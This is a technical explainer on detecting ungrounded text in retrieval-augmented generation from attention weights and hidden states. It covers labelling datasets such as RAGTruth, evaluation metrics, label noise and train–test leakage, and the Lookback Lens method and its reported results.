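# Detecting ungrounded output in retrieval-augmented generation from attention patterns and hidden states

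## What the detector must decide and which parts of the model it reads

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents for a user's question and places them in a language model's prompt, so that the model bases its answer on them instead of on what it retained from training. RAG makes invented detail rarer, but models still write things that the documents do not support. One line of research tries to detect such text using the model's internals, including how its attention spreads over the documents, how much particular layers add to the output, and the vectors that pass between layers.

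*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a large set of model responses with human labels, includes a typical case. A user asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to the supplied passage, a scan to learn the baby's sex is possible from 17 weeks, 3D scans work best between 20 and 32 weeks, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's response recommends waiting until 17 weeks to learn the sex, and booking a 3D scan "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The 17-week advice matches the passage, but the response gives the range for 3D scans as the range for the best pictures. The error is easy to miss because every number in the response also occurs in the passage. A good detector would flag only the claim about the best pictures.

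### Ungrounded text and false text

Text is *ungrounded* when the supplied passage does not support it, whether or not it is true. It may contradict the passage, as the ultrasound answer does, or add something absent from it. A passage can support text without repeating it word for word. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) counts a name in a summary as hallucinated only if a reader could not directly infer it from the source.

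Papers use different terms. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses "contextual hallucination", while *The HalluRAG Dataset* (Ridder and Schilling, 2024) uses "closed-domain hallucination". The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reserves "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the world.

A slightly extended example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how the two properties can differ. Suppose the passage reads, "Water has a smell. It boils at 100 °C at sea level."

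| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Passage supports it** | "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level." | "Water has a smell." |
| **Passage does not support it (ungrounded)** | "Water is odourless." | "Water boils at 80 °C at sea level." |

A detector of ungrounded text should accept the false answer "Water has a smell" if the retrieved passage contains that claim. The error comes from the passage, so the fix is better retrieval or better documents. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation if the cited document is wrong.

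Researchers disagree about how to label a statement that is true but unsupported by the passage, such as "Water is odourless." Niu and colleagues label such text as ungrounded, along with additions that may well be true, such as the claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when its record contains nothing on the subject. They reason that models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because stored knowledge goes out of date, and that RAG applications usually tell the model not to add facts without a reference. They also add a tag to these spans so that users with laxer needs can exclude them. Bao and colleagues instead have a "benign" category for additions that a reader would accept or welcome. In their set of summaries by ten models available in 2024, benign additions were the worst fault in 21% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the set contains only summaries on which automatic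 detectors disagreed. A practical advantage of the stricter rule is that annotators can apply it using only the passage.

Ridder and Schilling use a different definition, under which a statement is ungrounded only if it appears in neither the prompt nor the training data. People outside the developer usually cannot check the training data because it is vast and often unpublished. Ridder and Schilling therefore built their own dataset from facts that emerged after the models were trained, so that the passage is the only possible source.

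### Support and use

Whether a passage supports a sentence depends only on the two texts, while whether the model used the passage to write the sentence depends on the model's computation. If another model had produced the same sentence, the same passage would still support it. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) phrase the two questions as "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?". *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

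Support and causation can each occur without the other. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that receives a document containing "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and answers "Berlin". The model may have copied the name from the document or produced it from *parametric knowledge*, meaning what training stored in its weights. The answer is the same either way, and the document supports it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes the reverse, where a model misinterprets a fact in the document and writes something inaccurate, so the document caused the sentence but doesn't support it. The ultrasound answer looks like an example of this.

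Wallat and colleagues build both conditions into their definition of a faithful citation. The cited document must be among those retrieved, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. (Their "faithful" is thus more demanding than the survey's.) Testing the causal condition means changing the passage and observing the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete sentences from the passage and measure how far the probability of the original response falls:

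$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C', Q)$$

Here $R$ is the response, $Q$ the question, $C$ the passage and $C'$ the passage with some sentences removed. A large drop indicates that the removed sentences are important to the response.

Deletion works poorly when the model could have produced the answer without the passage, because the answer's probability then barely falls whichever source the model used. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) raises this objection and edits the passage instead. The researchers replace a number, most often a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and ask the question again. If the model gives the false number, it relied on the passage, and if it repeats the original, it relied on memory. Across six small open models from 2024, the share of testable claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 15.7% for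 Llama-3.1-8B.

These rates depend partly on how the test is designed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the real one, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. Abbas and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may resist an edited passage even though it relied on the unedited one. Even so, a model can use a passage that doesn't support its answer, or give an answer the passage supports without having used it. A detector that measures use but is trained on labels that record support can go wrong in either case.

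### The parts of a transformer

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. In RAG, the sequence contains the passage, the question and the answer so far, so each new token depends on all three.

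Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), which its *layers* update one after another. Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023 used in much of this research, has 32 layers.

The model's *attention heads* move information between tokens. When the model processes a token, each head assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one. The softmax function makes these weights positive and sum to one, so a head that places 0.7 of its weight on the passage has 0.3 left for the question, the answer so far and everything else. The head then multiplies a vector from each token by that token's weight and adds up the results. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, and they behave differently. Some are *copying heads*, which tend to carry the tokens they attend to into the output.

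The *feed-forward layer* then processes each token's vector separately. A common account treats the layer as a store of knowledge. It compares the incoming vector with learned patterns and adds a vector associated with each pattern, weighted by the strength of the match. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) adopts this account and takes feed-forward layers as the main site of parametric knowledge. But attention has already mixed information from the passage into the vector before it reaches a feed-forward layer, so what the layer adds also depends on the passage.

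Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running sum, the *residual stream*:

$$x_l^{\text{mid}} = x_{l-1} + \text{attention output}, \qquad x_l = x_l^{\text{mid}} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

For a given token, $x_l$ is the *hidden state* at layer $l$. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score per vocabulary entry, and applies softmax to turn the scores into probabilities.

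All hidden states have the same length, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying that final step early. This is the *logit lens*:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x_l) = \text{LayerNorm}(x_l)\,W_U$$

followed again by softmax. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and found that the readings for GPT-2 move fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts. For a prompt ending in "The capital of Germany is", an early layer might yield unrelated words and a late one "Berlin". A related technique, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as direct logit attribution, projects only what one layer has added, in order to isolate its contribution to each token's score.

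The lens is an approximation because it in effect sets to zero everything that later layers add to $x_l$ to produce the final hidden state. Training does not prepare the middle layers for this readout, so early readings can be poorly calibrated, as *The Latin Substrate* (2026) notes. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models from 2022, the top token is often just the input token in more than half of the layers. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. A reading is therefore evidence of what a hidden state contains, but much weaker evidence of how the model uses it.

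### What each signal should capture, and the access it needs

Ridder and Schilling sort detectors by their access to the model. Black-box methods use only the text. Gray-box methods also use the probabilities that the model assigned to its output tokens. White-box methods use the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. Getting these in practice requires running the model on one's own hardware. Some methods also need the stored weights. For example, the logit lens needs $W_U$, and Sun and colleagues identify copying heads by analysing the heads' weight matrices.

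| Signal | What it should capture | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | How strongly a head attends to the passage relative to the text already generated | Generator's attention weights |
| External context score | How closely a generated token matches the passage tokens that a head attends to | Generator's attention weights and hidden states |
| Parametric knowledge score | How far a feed-forward layer shifts the predicted next-token distribution | Generator's residual stream and unembedding matrix |
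| Probe on the generator | Any pattern in the hidden states that goes with ungrounded text | Generator's hidden states, and labelled examples |
| Probe on an observer | The same, in a second model that reads the finished response | Text from the generator; hidden states of the observer; labelled examples |
| Entailment checker or model judge | Whether the passage supports the text | Text only |

The *generator* is the model that wrote the response, and a *probe* is a small classifier trained on hidden states. The middle column lists what the researchers intended to measure. Chuang and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the generator attends less to the passage when its text is ungrounded, and Sun and colleagues call their two scores "intuitive proxies" that may not be exact.

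Which of these signals a user can obtain depends on their access to the model. Signals that read the generator's activations are unavailable for a closed model behind a commercial interface. Token probabilities are sometimes available. Ridder and Schilling report that many online services offered them in 2024, but Abbas and colleagues report that closed frontier models do not expose the ones their method needs, which are computed both with and without the passage. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) gets round the restriction with an *observer*, a separate open model that reads the passage, question and finished response in one pass while a probe reads its hidden states. This method needs only the generator's text, so it works with any generator. However, two identical responses to the same question and passage receive the same score even if one came from the passage and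 the other from memory, so an observer can help assess whether the passage supports a response but cannot show whether the generator used it.

### Measuring how well a detector works

Most detectors output a score that is higher for text more likely to be ungrounded. Suppose a detector scores ten responses. Four are ungrounded, with scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.30. Six are grounded, with scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

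*AUROC* is the chance that a random ungrounded response scores above a random grounded one, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one ungrounded and one grounded response. The ungrounded response scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

The other common measures need one. With a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags three responses (0.90, 0.80 and 0.70), two of them rightly. *Precision*, the share of flags that are right, is 2/3. *Recall*, the share of ungrounded responses that the detector flags, is 2/4. *F1* combines them as

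$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which comes to 0.57. If the threshold falls to 0.28, the detector flags six responses, including all four ungrounded ones. Precision stays at 2/3, recall rises to 1 and F1 to 0.80, with the AUROC unchanged. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of responses that are ungrounded in the first place.

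A detector is *calibrated* if its scores work as probabilities, so that roughly 80% of the responses scoring about 0.8 are ungrounded. Expected calibration error groups responses into bands by score and averages the gap between each band's mean score and its share of ungrounded responses, weighted by band size. With two bands split at 0.5, the upper band has a mean score of 0.80 and an ungrounded share of 0.67, and the lower band has 0.25 and 0.29, which gives an error of 0.065. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.875 but make the other measures much worse, since no response would then reach the threshold of 0.5.

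Which detector scores higher can depend on the measure. Rathmayr and colleagues compared their best single probe with LettuceDetect-large, a text classifier that marks unsupported spans, on RAGTruth responses written by six models from 2023. The probe ranked responses better, with an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.864, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it had a lower F1, 0.763 against 0.792.

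## Collecting labelled examples of ungrounded text

Developers need labelled examples to measure how well a detector works, and usually to train or tune it. Annotators make these examples by collecting responses with their retrieved passages, then marking the text that the passages don't support.

### How much text one label covers

A label can cover a token, a span (a run of words of any length), a sentence or a whole response. Researchers can convert finer labels into coarser ones, but not the reverse. Rathmayr and colleagues use RAGTruth's span labels to label a response ungrounded if it contains any unsupported span. This rule labels the whole ultrasound answer ungrounded, even though its 17-week advice is correct. Longer responses also have more places where an unsupported span can occur, and Niu and colleagues found that the number of such spans generally rises with response length.

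Finer labels take more work to collect because annotators have to agree on where an error starts and stops. Two RAGTruth annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses but only 78.8% on spans. In the ultrasound answer, one annotator could reasonably mark just the numbers, while another could mark the whole phrase about the best pictures.

With span labels, researchers must also choose which text to use as grounded examples. Chuang and colleagues tried two rules for Lookback Lens, their attention-based detector. With "predefined spans", the grounded examples are the text before the first marked span, the text after the last one, and every response with no marked span. This gives clean examples, but no spans are marked in advance when a model is writing. With a "sliding window", they take every run of eight tokens and label it ungrounded if it overlaps a marked span. A single unsupported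 token in the middle of a response therefore produces eight ungrounded windows, each containing seven supported tokens.

### RAGTruth

Much of the research on these detectors uses RAGTruth, which has 2,965 prompts for three tasks. In 989 prompts, the model answers an everyday question from three passages in MS MARCO, a public question-answering collection. In 1,033, it writes an overview of a restaurant or nightlife venue from a structured Yelp record and up to three Yelp customer reviews. In the other 943, it summarises a news article. Six models from 2023 responded to every prompt, for a total of 17,790 responses.

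The annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields and earned $25 an hour. They saw each passage on one page with all six responses and marked the unsupported words. Two people labelled each response independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably.

They also sorted the spans by whether the text conflicts with the passage or adds to it, and by whether the fault is evident or subtle. An example of an evident conflict is a response in which a team airlifts 500 injured people to Kathmandu, when according to the article most of them went by road. Another response makes a subtle addition by giving a bar's happy hour as 4 pm to 7 pm daily, when the review only calls it amazing. Additions were much more common than conflicts, especially in question answering.

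The annotators marked 14,289 spans in 7,664 responses, or 43.1% of all responses. The share was 68.6% for the business overviews, 29.8% for news summaries and 29.1% for question answering.

Niu and colleagues drew 150 prompts at random from each task for testing. This gives 2,700 test responses and leaves 15,090 for training. The rates of ungrounded responses differ widely between generators:

| Generator (2023) | Ungrounded, all 2,965 prompts | Ungrounded, 450 test prompts |
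|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 47.0% | 38.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 56.6% | 46.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 61.8% | 50.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 65.9% | 55.8% |

The test rates come from Rathmayr and colleagues, and the other rates are calculated from Niu and colleagues' counts. All six generators produce ungrounded responses less often on the test prompts. Overall, 34.9% of test responses are ungrounded, compared with about 45% of training responses, so a detector whose probabilities fit the training set would tend to overestimate how likely test responses are to be ungrounded.

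These rates depend heavily on how the annotators handle null fields in the Yelp records. Null means the information is missing, but models often treat it as "no". If a response then denies that a restaurant has outdoor seating, the annotators count the denial as an unsupported addition. This rule accounts for 1,642 spans, including 209 of the 354 marked in GPT-4's business overviews. A developer who accepts null as "no" would therefore find GPT-4 much more reliable than the table indicates. These null-based spans have their own tag, and another 1,928 spans are tagged as additions that may be true. Together the two tags cover up to a quarter of all spans.

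*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) reports that Sun and colleagues later added responses from Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, to the test set. Sun and colleagues also use a second dataset, Dolly (AC), with prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers. "AC" stands for "accurate context", meaning each prompt includes a passage with the information the task needs.

### Natural and induced errors

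The errors in RAGTruth are natural, meaning that nobody asked the models to make them. Prompting a model to make errors is cheaper. HaluEval, a 2023 dataset, contains hallucinated responses that GPT-3.5 was prompted to write, alongside good ones from human annotators. Rathmayr and colleagues could draw 30,000 samples from it.

Chuang and colleagues rejected HaluEval because its grounded and ungrounded examples have different origins, so a classifier could score well by learning to recognise GPT-3.5's writing. They also argue that a model's attention weights are more meaningful for text that the model wrote itself. If a researcher runs text from another source through the model, the weights show how the model processes that text, not how it would have produced it.

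Natural errors are harder to collect from good models because they make few of them. Only 42 of GPT-4's 450 test responses in RAGTruth are ungrounded. When Rathmayr and colleagues averaged their probe's score with LettuceDetect's, the combination had an AUROC of 0.872 on GPT-4's responses, with a 95% interval from 0.807 to 0.930. This interval is too wide to separate most competing detectors. For a generator that makes even fewer errors, annotators would have to read many more responses to get an equally narrow interval.

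### Labels from a language model

Chuang and colleagues rejected HaluEval and made their own examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat summarised 1,000 CNN/Daily Mail news articles and answered 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with three documents, and the one containing the answer was always in the middle. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, then received the source text, a reference answer and the response. It wrote an explanation, gave a verdict and listed any unsupported phrases. It labelled 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers as fully supported.

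The labelling cost about $28. At the rate Niu and colleagues paid, that would buy little more than an hour of one annotator's time.

Chuang and colleagues showed reviewers GPT-4o's verdicts on 70 summaries and asked whether each was right. The majority accepted 68, which the paper reports as 97% agreement with human judgement. In a similar check on question answering, they accepted 47 of 50. This is decent evidence for the verdicts on whole responses, although people who see a verdict first may be inclined to accept it. It is weaker evidence for the training labels, which depend on the exact phrases GPT-4o listed. The 70 summaries also came from a different news collection, XSum.

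Ridder and Schilling used GPT-4o to label sentences in HalluRAG. They started with Wikipedia sentences whose references all date from after 22 February 2024, when the models they studied (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B) had already been released. GPT-4o wrote a question about each sentence and copied the answer from it, and the researchers confirmed that the answer appeared there word for word.

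Ridder and Schilling then put each question into two prompts, an answerable one with the Wikipedia passage containing the answer and an unanswerable one with text from an unrelated article, as can happen when a search system retrieves the wrong document. To vary the prompts, they chose at random among three templates, three passage lengths (350, 550 or 750 characters) and three numbers of passages (one, three or five).

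The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether each sentence of the response conflicted with the source, whether it was grounded in the source, whether it contained factual information, and whether it failed to give a clear answer. They used a fixed table to convert each combination of results into "hallucinated", "non-hallucinated" or "invalid", depending on whether the prompt was answerable, and dropped the invalid sentences. If the prompt lacks the answer, a sentence declining to answer counts as grounded, so classifiers trained on HalluRAG may learn to recognise refusals instead of unsupported claims.

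Ridder and Schilling compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels for 274 sentences. The labels matched for 268 of them (97.81%), and the researchers considered the other six debatable.

HalluRAG has 19,731 labelled sentences. About 21% of the sentences from Llama-2-7B are ungrounded, compared with about 10% from Mistral-7B. For Llama-2-7B, the rate was around 16% with one prompt template and between 32% and 40% with another. The rate depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a developer who rewrites a prompt should measure it again. Ridder and Schilling note that GPT-4o's questions closely follow the wording of the passages, unlike questions from real users.

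Using recent facts prevents models from answering from parametric knowledge only for a while, because later models may have trained on the same Wikipedia articles. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) uses facts from after 23 May 2024 for a successor dataset, RAGognize. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, some with typing errors or misleading hints, and the irrelevant passages are now similar in content to the relevant one. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 18,492 responses token by token. One person checked 100 of them at the whole-response level, which gave an F1 of 0.954. Ridder and colleagues call this check preliminary, and it did not test the token labels. The responses come from Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Mistral-7B, so the dataset covers only errors made by models from 2023 and 2024.

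*RAGBench* covers a wider range of subjects, with about 100,000 examples from twelve datasets in five domains. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses it for testing. One of the twelve datasets, DelucionQA, has human labels for answers to questions about car manuals.

### Splitting the data by passage

Six models responded to each RAGTruth prompt, so if a researcher split individual responses at random in the same proportions, fewer than one test response in 10,000 would have a passage that was not also in the training set. A classifier could then score well on the test set by remembering passages. For example, it might learn that most models make mistakes on a particular Yelp record, and flag every response about that restaurant without detecting anything in the response itself.

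All the examples that derive from one passage belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. Niu and colleagues drew whole prompts for the test set, so all six responses to a prompt stay together. Researchers who make further splits need to do the same. Related examples also occur in HalluRAG, where each question appears in two prompts and the same model may answer at up to four levels of numerical precision. When examples are sliding windows of eight tokens, neighbouring ones share seven.

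How much a leak matters depends on the classifier. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probe without one generator's responses and tested it on that generator. Leaving the generator out changed the average AUROC by +0.002 to +0.004 when the test passages remained in training with the other five models' responses, and by −0.003 when they removed those passages too. Passage overlap therefore made little difference to this probe, which is linear and has only 513 parameters, but a larger classifier has more room to memorise.

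### Wrong labels

Yeh and colleagues examined 40 mistakes their own detector made on RAGTruth, 20 of them false alarms and 20 misses. They attribute most of these to incorrect labels or poor retrieved documents. This suggests that RAGTruth understates how well detectors work, but the sample can't be used to estimate how common label errors are in the whole dataset, because a correct prediction counts as a mistake when the label is wrong, which concentrates label errors among the mistakes. They were also judging their own method. And a poor document does not make a label wrong, since a response that goes beyond a useless passage is still ungrounded.

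Even a few wrong labels limit the score that a detector can reach. Suppose a perfect detector ranks every truly ungrounded response above every truly grounded one. Let $a$ be the share of "ungrounded" labels that are wrong and $b$ the share of "grounded" labels that are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, its measured AUROC will be

$$1 - \frac{a+b}{2}$$

Label errors lower a detector's measured AUROC most when ungrounded text is rare. If 100 responses have 35 "ungrounded" labels and 65 "grounded" ones, roughly the proportions in RAGTruth's test set, and three labels of each kind are wrong, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of 0.934. With 9 "ungrounded" labels and 91 "grounded" ones, close to the proportions for GPT-4, the same six errors lower its AUROC to 0.817.

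A detector trained on the same kind of labels can exceed this limit because it may learn the annotators' habits as well as their judgements. For example, if it learns to flag denials based on a null field, it will score higher on the RAGTruth test set, where the annotators followed the same rule, but this won't help a developer who reads null as "no". Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own probe. Its training and test labels follow the same annotation convention, so a high test score alone doesn't show that the probe detects missing support rather than that convention.

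## Measuring attention to the passage: the lookback ratio

Lookback Lens (Chuang et al., July 2024) uses only attention weights to test the hypothesis that a model attends less to the passage when it generates ungrounded text. For each generated token, the method computes one number for each attention head. A linear classifier learns from labelled spans which heads' numbers are associated with ungrounded text.

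### From attention weights to a score

Suppose the passage has $N$ tokens and the model has already written $n$ tokens of its response. For each head, the method takes the average attention weight per passage token and the average per generated token:

$$A_{\text{passage}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{passage}} \alpha_i, \qquad A_{\text{generated}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{generated}} \alpha_j$$

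The *lookback ratio* is the first average divided by the sum of both:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{passage}}}{A_{\text{passage}} + A_{\text{generated}}}$$

A ratio of 0.5 means the average passage token gets as much attention as the average generated token. Before the model writes its first token, $n$ is zero and the ratio is undefined, so a developer has to skip that step or fill in a default.

For Llama-2-7B, this gives a vector of 1,024 ratios for every generated token. To score a span, the method averages the vectors of its tokens into one vector $\bar{v}$ and applies logistic regression:

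$$P(\text{grounded}) = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{v} + b)$$

Here $w$ holds one weight per head, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training therefore fits 1,025 numbers. Chuang and colleagues label grounded text 1, so the score that should be high for ungrounded text is $1 - P$.

The spans are either predefined or eight-token sliding windows, as described earlier. A 100-token response yields 93 windows. A window counts as ungrounded if even one token is unsupported, but that token contributes only an eighth of the averaged vector. This is one reason to expect lower scores on windows than on predefined spans.

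The model computes its attention before the software picks the next token, so the ratios at that step are the same whether the answer continues with "Berlin" or "Paris". In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) argue that the attention at each step describes the previous token, so they take a token's features from the step after the model generates it. This shift makes little difference for an eight-token window, because seven of the eight steps stay the same, but it matters more for a detector that scores single tokens.

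The developer also needs software that returns the attention weights. Matys and colleagues note that FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention, does not provide them. In some models, certain layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, so the weights from those layers no longer cover the whole passage once the text is longer than the window.

### The ratio changes with position

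If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a 400-token passage and 0.4 on 20 generated tokens, the averages per token are 0.0015 and 0.02, so the lookback ratio is 0.0015/0.0215, or 0.07. If the head still splits its attention 0.6 to 0.4 once the model has generated 200 tokens, the average per generated token falls to 0.002 and the ratio rises to 0.43, about six times as high. A longer passage lowers the ratio. With 200 generated tokens and a 4,000-token passage, the same split would give 0.07 again.

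Replacing the averages with a head's total attention to the passage doesn't remove the problem for all heads. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, its lookback ratio stays at 0.5, but its total attention to the passage falls as the response grows.

| Head's behaviour (400 passage tokens) | Measure | 20 generated tokens | 200 generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split of 0.6 to 0.4 | Lookback ratio | 0.07 | 0.43 |
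| Fixed split of 0.6 to 0.4 | Total on passage | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Even spread over all tokens | Lookback ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even spread over all tokens | Total on passage | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Errors may not occur evenly through a response. If they cluster near the end, a classifier can score well above 0.5 by using the ratios to estimate how far along the response is, without detecting missing support.

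One remedy is to give the classifier the position explicitly. Matys and colleagues, whose main feature is the total, add the passage's share of all the tokens so far, which is $N/(N+n)$ if the input contains nothing else. For the lookback ratio, a little algebra shows what the extra feature should be. If $p$ is the head's total attention to the passage and $g$ its total attention to the generated text, then

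$$\log\frac{R}{1-R} = \log\frac{p}{g} + \log\frac{n}{N}$$

The first term on the right is the head's split, and the second depends only on the two lengths. In the example, subtracting the second term gives 0.41 at both positions. A developer can convert each ratio to its log-odds (the left-hand side) and add $\log(n/N)$ as one more feature. A linear classifier can then remove the length term or keep it, whichever fits the training data. This follows from the formula but would need testing on real responses. A classifier that receives the position can also use it as a shortcut, so the developer should check that the detector still works when the grounded and ungrounded examples come from similar positions.

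Some evidence suggests that longer inputs alone do little harm to detection. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on the Llama-2-7B news summaries, using prompts and responses that totaled up to about 1,200 tokens, then tested them on totals of up to about 2,700. Lookback Lens had an AUROC of 0.739, about the same as on an ordinary split. But the test provides little evidence about long responses, because Chuang and colleagues had capped responses at 256 tokens, so most of the extra length must come from the articles.

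### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights sum to one, so they must go somewhere even when no token is useful. Many heads put much of their attention on the first token of the sequence, which is often a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*.

Attention sinks can distort the lookback ratio. According to Matys and colleagues, Lookback Lens counts the entire prompt as context, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's question. Any attention on the first token then counts as attention to the passage.

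Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a 400-token prompt. It might put all of that on the passage sentence about 3D scans, or it might put 0.85 on the start marker and at most 0.05 on the passage. In both cases, the lookback ratio is 0.31 after 20 generated tokens and 0.82 after 200. A head that attends mostly to the start marker can therefore appear to attend more to the passage as the response grows.

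Matys and colleagues avoid this by counting only the passage's own tokens. But attention to the sink may itself be informative. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) studied reports that Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, two models from 2024, wrote from up to 15 documents. It measured each head's attention to the first token, the sink, as the model wrote the number of a cited source. Heads attended to the sink more when the citation was correct than when it was wrong. Dassen and colleagues suggest that models use the sink when they combine information from a long context, which differs from the view that it is a place for unused attention.

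The data contain only 301 citations from the smaller model and 572 from the larger one, and citation numbers are unusual tokens, so the result may not carry over to ordinary text. Still, the result is a reason to record attention to the first token as a separate feature instead of discarding it.

### Results on the same task

Chuang and colleagues compared Lookback Lens with a logistic regression on the 4,096 numbers of Llama-2-7B's hidden state at layer 28. They used two-fold validation: the classifier trains on half of the data, is scored on the other half, and then the halves swap. The AUROCs on the held-out halves were:

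| Task and span type | Lookback Lens | Hidden state, layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, predefined spans | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Summarisation, predefined spans | 0.888 | 0.833 |
| Question answering, eight-token windows | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Summarisation, eight-token windows | 0.853 | 0.952 |

On predefined spans, Lookback Lens and the hidden-state classifier perform equally well for question answering, and Lookback Lens performs better for summarisation. On windows, the hidden-state classifier scores about 0.1 higher.

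The hidden-state scores on windows look too high. Windows should be harder than predefined spans because many of them mix supported and unsupported tokens. Lookback Lens does score lower on windows, but the hidden-state classifier scores higher on them. The classifier's gap between training and held-out data is only about 0.02 on windows, compared with 0.09 and 0.17 on predefined spans. When Chuang and colleagues applied it to the other task, its AUROC on windows fell below 0.6.

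A leak between the training and test halves would explain all of this. Frasca and colleagues report that Chuang and colleagues split the data at random, in a way that could put text from the same response in both halves. Neighbouring windows overlap almost entirely and usually have the same label. If the split assigns windows individually, three quarters of the test windows (excluding those at the ends of a response) have at least one immediate neighbour in the training half. A classifier that memorises training windows would then recognise near-copies in the test half. The hidden-state classifier has four times as many weights as Lookback Lens, so it has more capacity to memorise.

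Frasca and colleagues first confirmed that they could reproduce the original Lookback Lens results from the published data. They then divided the data by whole response, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and scored single tokens instead of windows:

| Detector (single tokens, split by response) | Question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, original settings | 0.708 | 0.719 |
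| Lookback Lens, tuned | 0.719 | 0.744 |
| Hidden state, layer 24 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Hidden state, layer 28 | 0.716 | 0.701 |
| Token probabilities | 0.498 | 0.544 |

The hidden-state classifier no longer has a large lead. With tuning, Lookback Lens scores slightly below the better hidden-state layer on question answering and slightly above it on summarisation. The only tuning is choosing the strength of the penalty on large weights, which Chuang and colleagues left at the software's default. This takes little compute and adds 0.025 to the summarisation score.

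Frasca and colleagues changed both the split and the length of text per score, so their results don't show how much of the drop comes from the leak. Single tokens may be harder to classify. Matys and colleagues kept the eight-token windows and saw a similar pattern when they trained on Natural Questions. Their layer-28 classifier had an AUROC of 0.946 in cross-validation but 0.727 on HotPotQA, another question-answering dataset. Lookback Lens fell from 0.833 to 0.752. The change of dataset could account for some of the loss in both cases.

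These tests suggest that a developer should expect an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.75 for short pieces of new text from Llama-2-7B, rather than the 0.85 to 0.97 in the original window results. The scores on predefined spans may hold up better because those spans don't overlap, but a random split could still put one span from a response in the training set and another in the test set.

### Which heads carry the signal

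To find out whether a few heads do most of the work, Chuang and colleagues ranked them by their weights in the trained classifier and retrained it on the top few. They trained on predefined spans from one task and tested on the other:

| Heads used | Trained on QA, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on QA |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| 100 with the largest weights of either sign | 0.828 | 0.811 |
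| 10 with the largest weights of either sign | 0.712 | 0.792 |
| 100 with the most positive weights | 0.754 | 0.744 |
| 100 with the most negative weights | 0.744 | 0.730 |

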